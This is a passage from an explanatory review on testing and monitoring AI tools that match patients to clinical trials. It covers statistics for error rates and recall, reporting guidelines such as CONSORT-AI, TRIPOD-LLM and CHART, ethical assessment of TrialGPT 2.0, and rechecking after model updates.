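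One false number among the 300 would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 suggestions without an error. A test that large might be worthwhile for a popular chatbot, because a 1% rate would mean 1,000 false numbers in 100,000 suggestions.

The calculation fails if the 300 suggestions are ten each for 30 patients, because suggestions in the same answer aren't independent. The chatbot may copy all ten numbers correctly when its search works, but get several wrong when the search fails and it answers from memory. In the extreme case, all ten are right or all ten are wrong, so the test has only 30 independent results and the upper limit is about 10%.

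Most real cases lie between these extremes, and a standard formula gives the number of independent results that the test is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the total number of suggestions, m is the number per patient, and ρ (rho) measures how strongly errors cluster within an answer, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. With ten suggestions per patient and a ρ of 0.5, 300 suggestions provide about as much information as 55 independent ones, and the upper limit on the error rate is about 5%. We can't estimate ρ from a test that finds no errors, because there are none to compare.

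A simpler test uses 300 patients and counts a failure whenever any of a patient's ten numbers is false. If there are no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of similar patients would get a false number. The patients must resemble the tool's real users, because a test of 300 people with common cancers would show little about how the tool performs for rare ones.

Measuring recall also requires many patients. If a tool finds the best trial for 90 of 100 patients, its true rate is probably between 83% and 94%. If only 20 of those patients are over 75 and it succeeds for 18, the range for that group is 70% to 97%, which is too wide to rule out a serious problem. Testers should therefore recruit extra patients from the groups they are worried about. They can also count how often the verdict changes between paired notes.

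Models can also give different answers to the same question. Ko and colleagues cite a simulation in which GPT-4o diagnosed the same four emergency cases hundreds of times. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 89.4% as the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, rose from 0 to 1. Testers should use the same settings as the released product and ask each question several times. The repeats show how stable the answers are, but they don't increase the number of patients tested.

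### What the reporting guidelines require

Reporting guidelines are checklists of what researchers should disclose about a study. *Building a Safe and Transparent Workflow* compares several and shows that each covers a different type of study. SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI cover randomised trials, and DECIDE-AI, by Vasey and colleagues, covers early live studies.

Two newer guidelines are specific to language models. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) lists 19 main items, 14 of which apply to every study. *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025) presents CHART, a 12-item guideline developed with 531 people. The final panel of 48 included four patient partners.

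| Guideline | Type of study | What researchers testing a trial-finding tool would have to report |
|---|---|---|
| SPIRIT-AI | Plan for a randomised trial | The tool's version, what information it will receive and how the team will look for errors |
| CONSORT-AI | Results of a randomised trial | The version used, the handling of poor or missing information, the errors found and the effect on decisions |
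| DECIDE-AI | Early, small study in real care | How staff used the tool, safety problems and any changes made during the study |
| TRIPOD-LLM | Development or testing of a language model | The model's last training date, the dates of the test data, agreement between the people who labelled the cases and results after any update |
| CHART | Test of a chatbot's health advice, without randomisation or follow-up | The exact prompts, the date and place of each query, every response, the definition of a correct answer and any harmful answers |

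Researchers often leave this information out. Ko and colleagues checked 74 reports from the 73 trials they reviewed against CONSORT-AI. Only 17 (23%) reported the version fully, and none of the 72 to which the item applied fully described how the researchers handled poor or missing input. The reviewers were strict, counting an item as reported only if the report covered every part of it. But reporting was also incomplete for chatbots built for cancer patients. None of the eight studies that Jeong and colleagues reviewed published its prompts in full.

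CONSORT-AI dates from 2020 and doesn't fit language models well. Reporting only "GPT-4" doesn't identify the model, because OpenAI released several versions under that name. Ko and colleagues want an extension that would cover the exact version, any search components, the date of use, the hidden instructions, the settings, and whether researchers used the public website or a programming interface. The website can add instructions or web search that the researchers don't control.

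None of these guidelines sets a pass mark, so a tool could be dangerous even if its report follows every item. Testers should therefore choose their pass marks before they see any results. The experts surveyed for *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials* similarly agreed that researchers should fix outcomes and reference standards in advance.

### Seven ethical elements

Fang and colleagues assessed their system, TrialGPT 2.0, against seven ethical elements that Rentzepis and colleagues had set out for AI in trial recruitment, and concluded that it addressed all seven. The last column lists questions that remain.

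| Element | What the TrialGPT 2.0 team did | What remains to test |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | Listed reasons for and against each trial, with missing facts | Whether the stated reasons really determine the rating |
| Reliability and validity | Tested old notes, live cases and invented patients | Whether more patients enrol |
| Privacy and security | Required no names and kept web users' inputs for at most 24 hours | Whether users type in names anyway |
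| Inclusivity and bias | Used no task-specific training data and tested in varied clinics | Accuracy for separate groups of patients |
| Safety, oversight and accountability | Left final decisions to clinicians | Whether clinicians notice wrongly rejected trials |
| Transparency | Released NIH-TrialBench and the code for its benchmark tests | How a closed commercial model affects the results |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Measured clinicians' time and the computing required | Whether access improves for people far from large hospitals |

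The answer on bias is the weakest. Avoiding task-specific training data removes one source of bias, but GPT-4.1 could still have learned biases from its general training. Including varied clinics helps only if the team compares results between patient groups, and the main results don't break down accuracy by age, sex or race.

Ethics boards can also use the *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025), which MRCT Center developed for them with the ethics review company WCG. It covers bias, systems that change as they learn, identifiable data and human oversight. CT:IQ's *Using AI in Clinical Trial Recruitment* (2025) offers recruitment staff practical guidance from Australia, including a section on overseeing AI.

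### Monitoring after release

Fang and colleagues treat any substantial change to the model, prompts, search method, trial list or matching rules as a new version that needs local testing before clinical use. Their trial list changes every week, so a full retest each time would be impractical. A reasonable compromise is to run automatic checks after routine updates to the list and retest on the full reference set whenever the model or its instructions change.

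The retest should compare individual verdicts as well as overall scores. Suppose the old and new versions are each right on 180 of 200 cases. The new version may still have corrected ten old errors and made ten new ones. If most of the new errors affect patients with rare cancers, the new version has a serious problem that the unchanged 90% score doesn't show.

Companies can update a commercial model without telling its users. To detect such changes, a hospital could run the same 50 cases every week and investigate when more verdicts change than usual. It should first measure the usual variation by running the cases several times on one version.

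#### Automatic checks and error reports

Software should check every suggested trial against the registry, block any that fails and record the failure. A sudden increase in blocked trials would reveal a fault even if no user saw it. If a user saves a list of trials, the software should check it again later and tell the user when a trial closes.

Users and trial coordinators also need an easy way to report errors. A coordinator who gets five calls from ineligible people about the same trial has probably found a mistake in how the tool reads that trial's criteria. But these reports can't reveal matches the tool missed, so hospitals should keep checking random samples of rejected patients, and the makers of search tools should repeat the expert comparison.

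The maker should switch off suggestions immediately if a false number reaches a user despite the automatic check, or if an answer contributes to someone stopping effective treatment. Suggestions should stay off until the maker finds the cause.

#### Following patients to enrolment

With permission, a hospital can record whether each recommended trial led to a discussion, a call to the site, formal screening and enrolment, and why patients dropped out. If many patients fail screening on the same criterion, the tool probably misreads it or the registry record leaves it out. Better matching won't help if most patients never hear about the trial.

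These records can't show how many patients would have enrolled without the tool. A hospital group could find out by introducing it at randomly chosen clinics first and at the others a few months later, and comparing enrollment between the two groups in the meantime.

#### Do models change too fast for trials?

The model tested in a randomised trial may be out of date by the time the results are published. Ko and colleagues found 39 reports of such trials from 2025 and 25 from roughly the first three months of 2026. Researchers can therefore run these trials in large numbers, but running them quickly does not ensure that the model is still current at publication.

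A randomised trial can measure whether using a model raises enrolment, while a retest on the reference set can show within days whether a new model judges eligibility at least as well as the old one. The higher enrolment in the heart failure study probably came mostly from faster screening, so that result could well hold for a newer model.

Some evidence supports this approach. TrialGPT 2.0 performed similarly when Fang and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Ibrahim and colleagues found that a newer Qwen model did worse than an older one, so skipping the retest is risky. A new randomised trial is necessary when an update changes what people do with the tool, for example if a system that used to send matches to a coordinator starts contacting patients itself.
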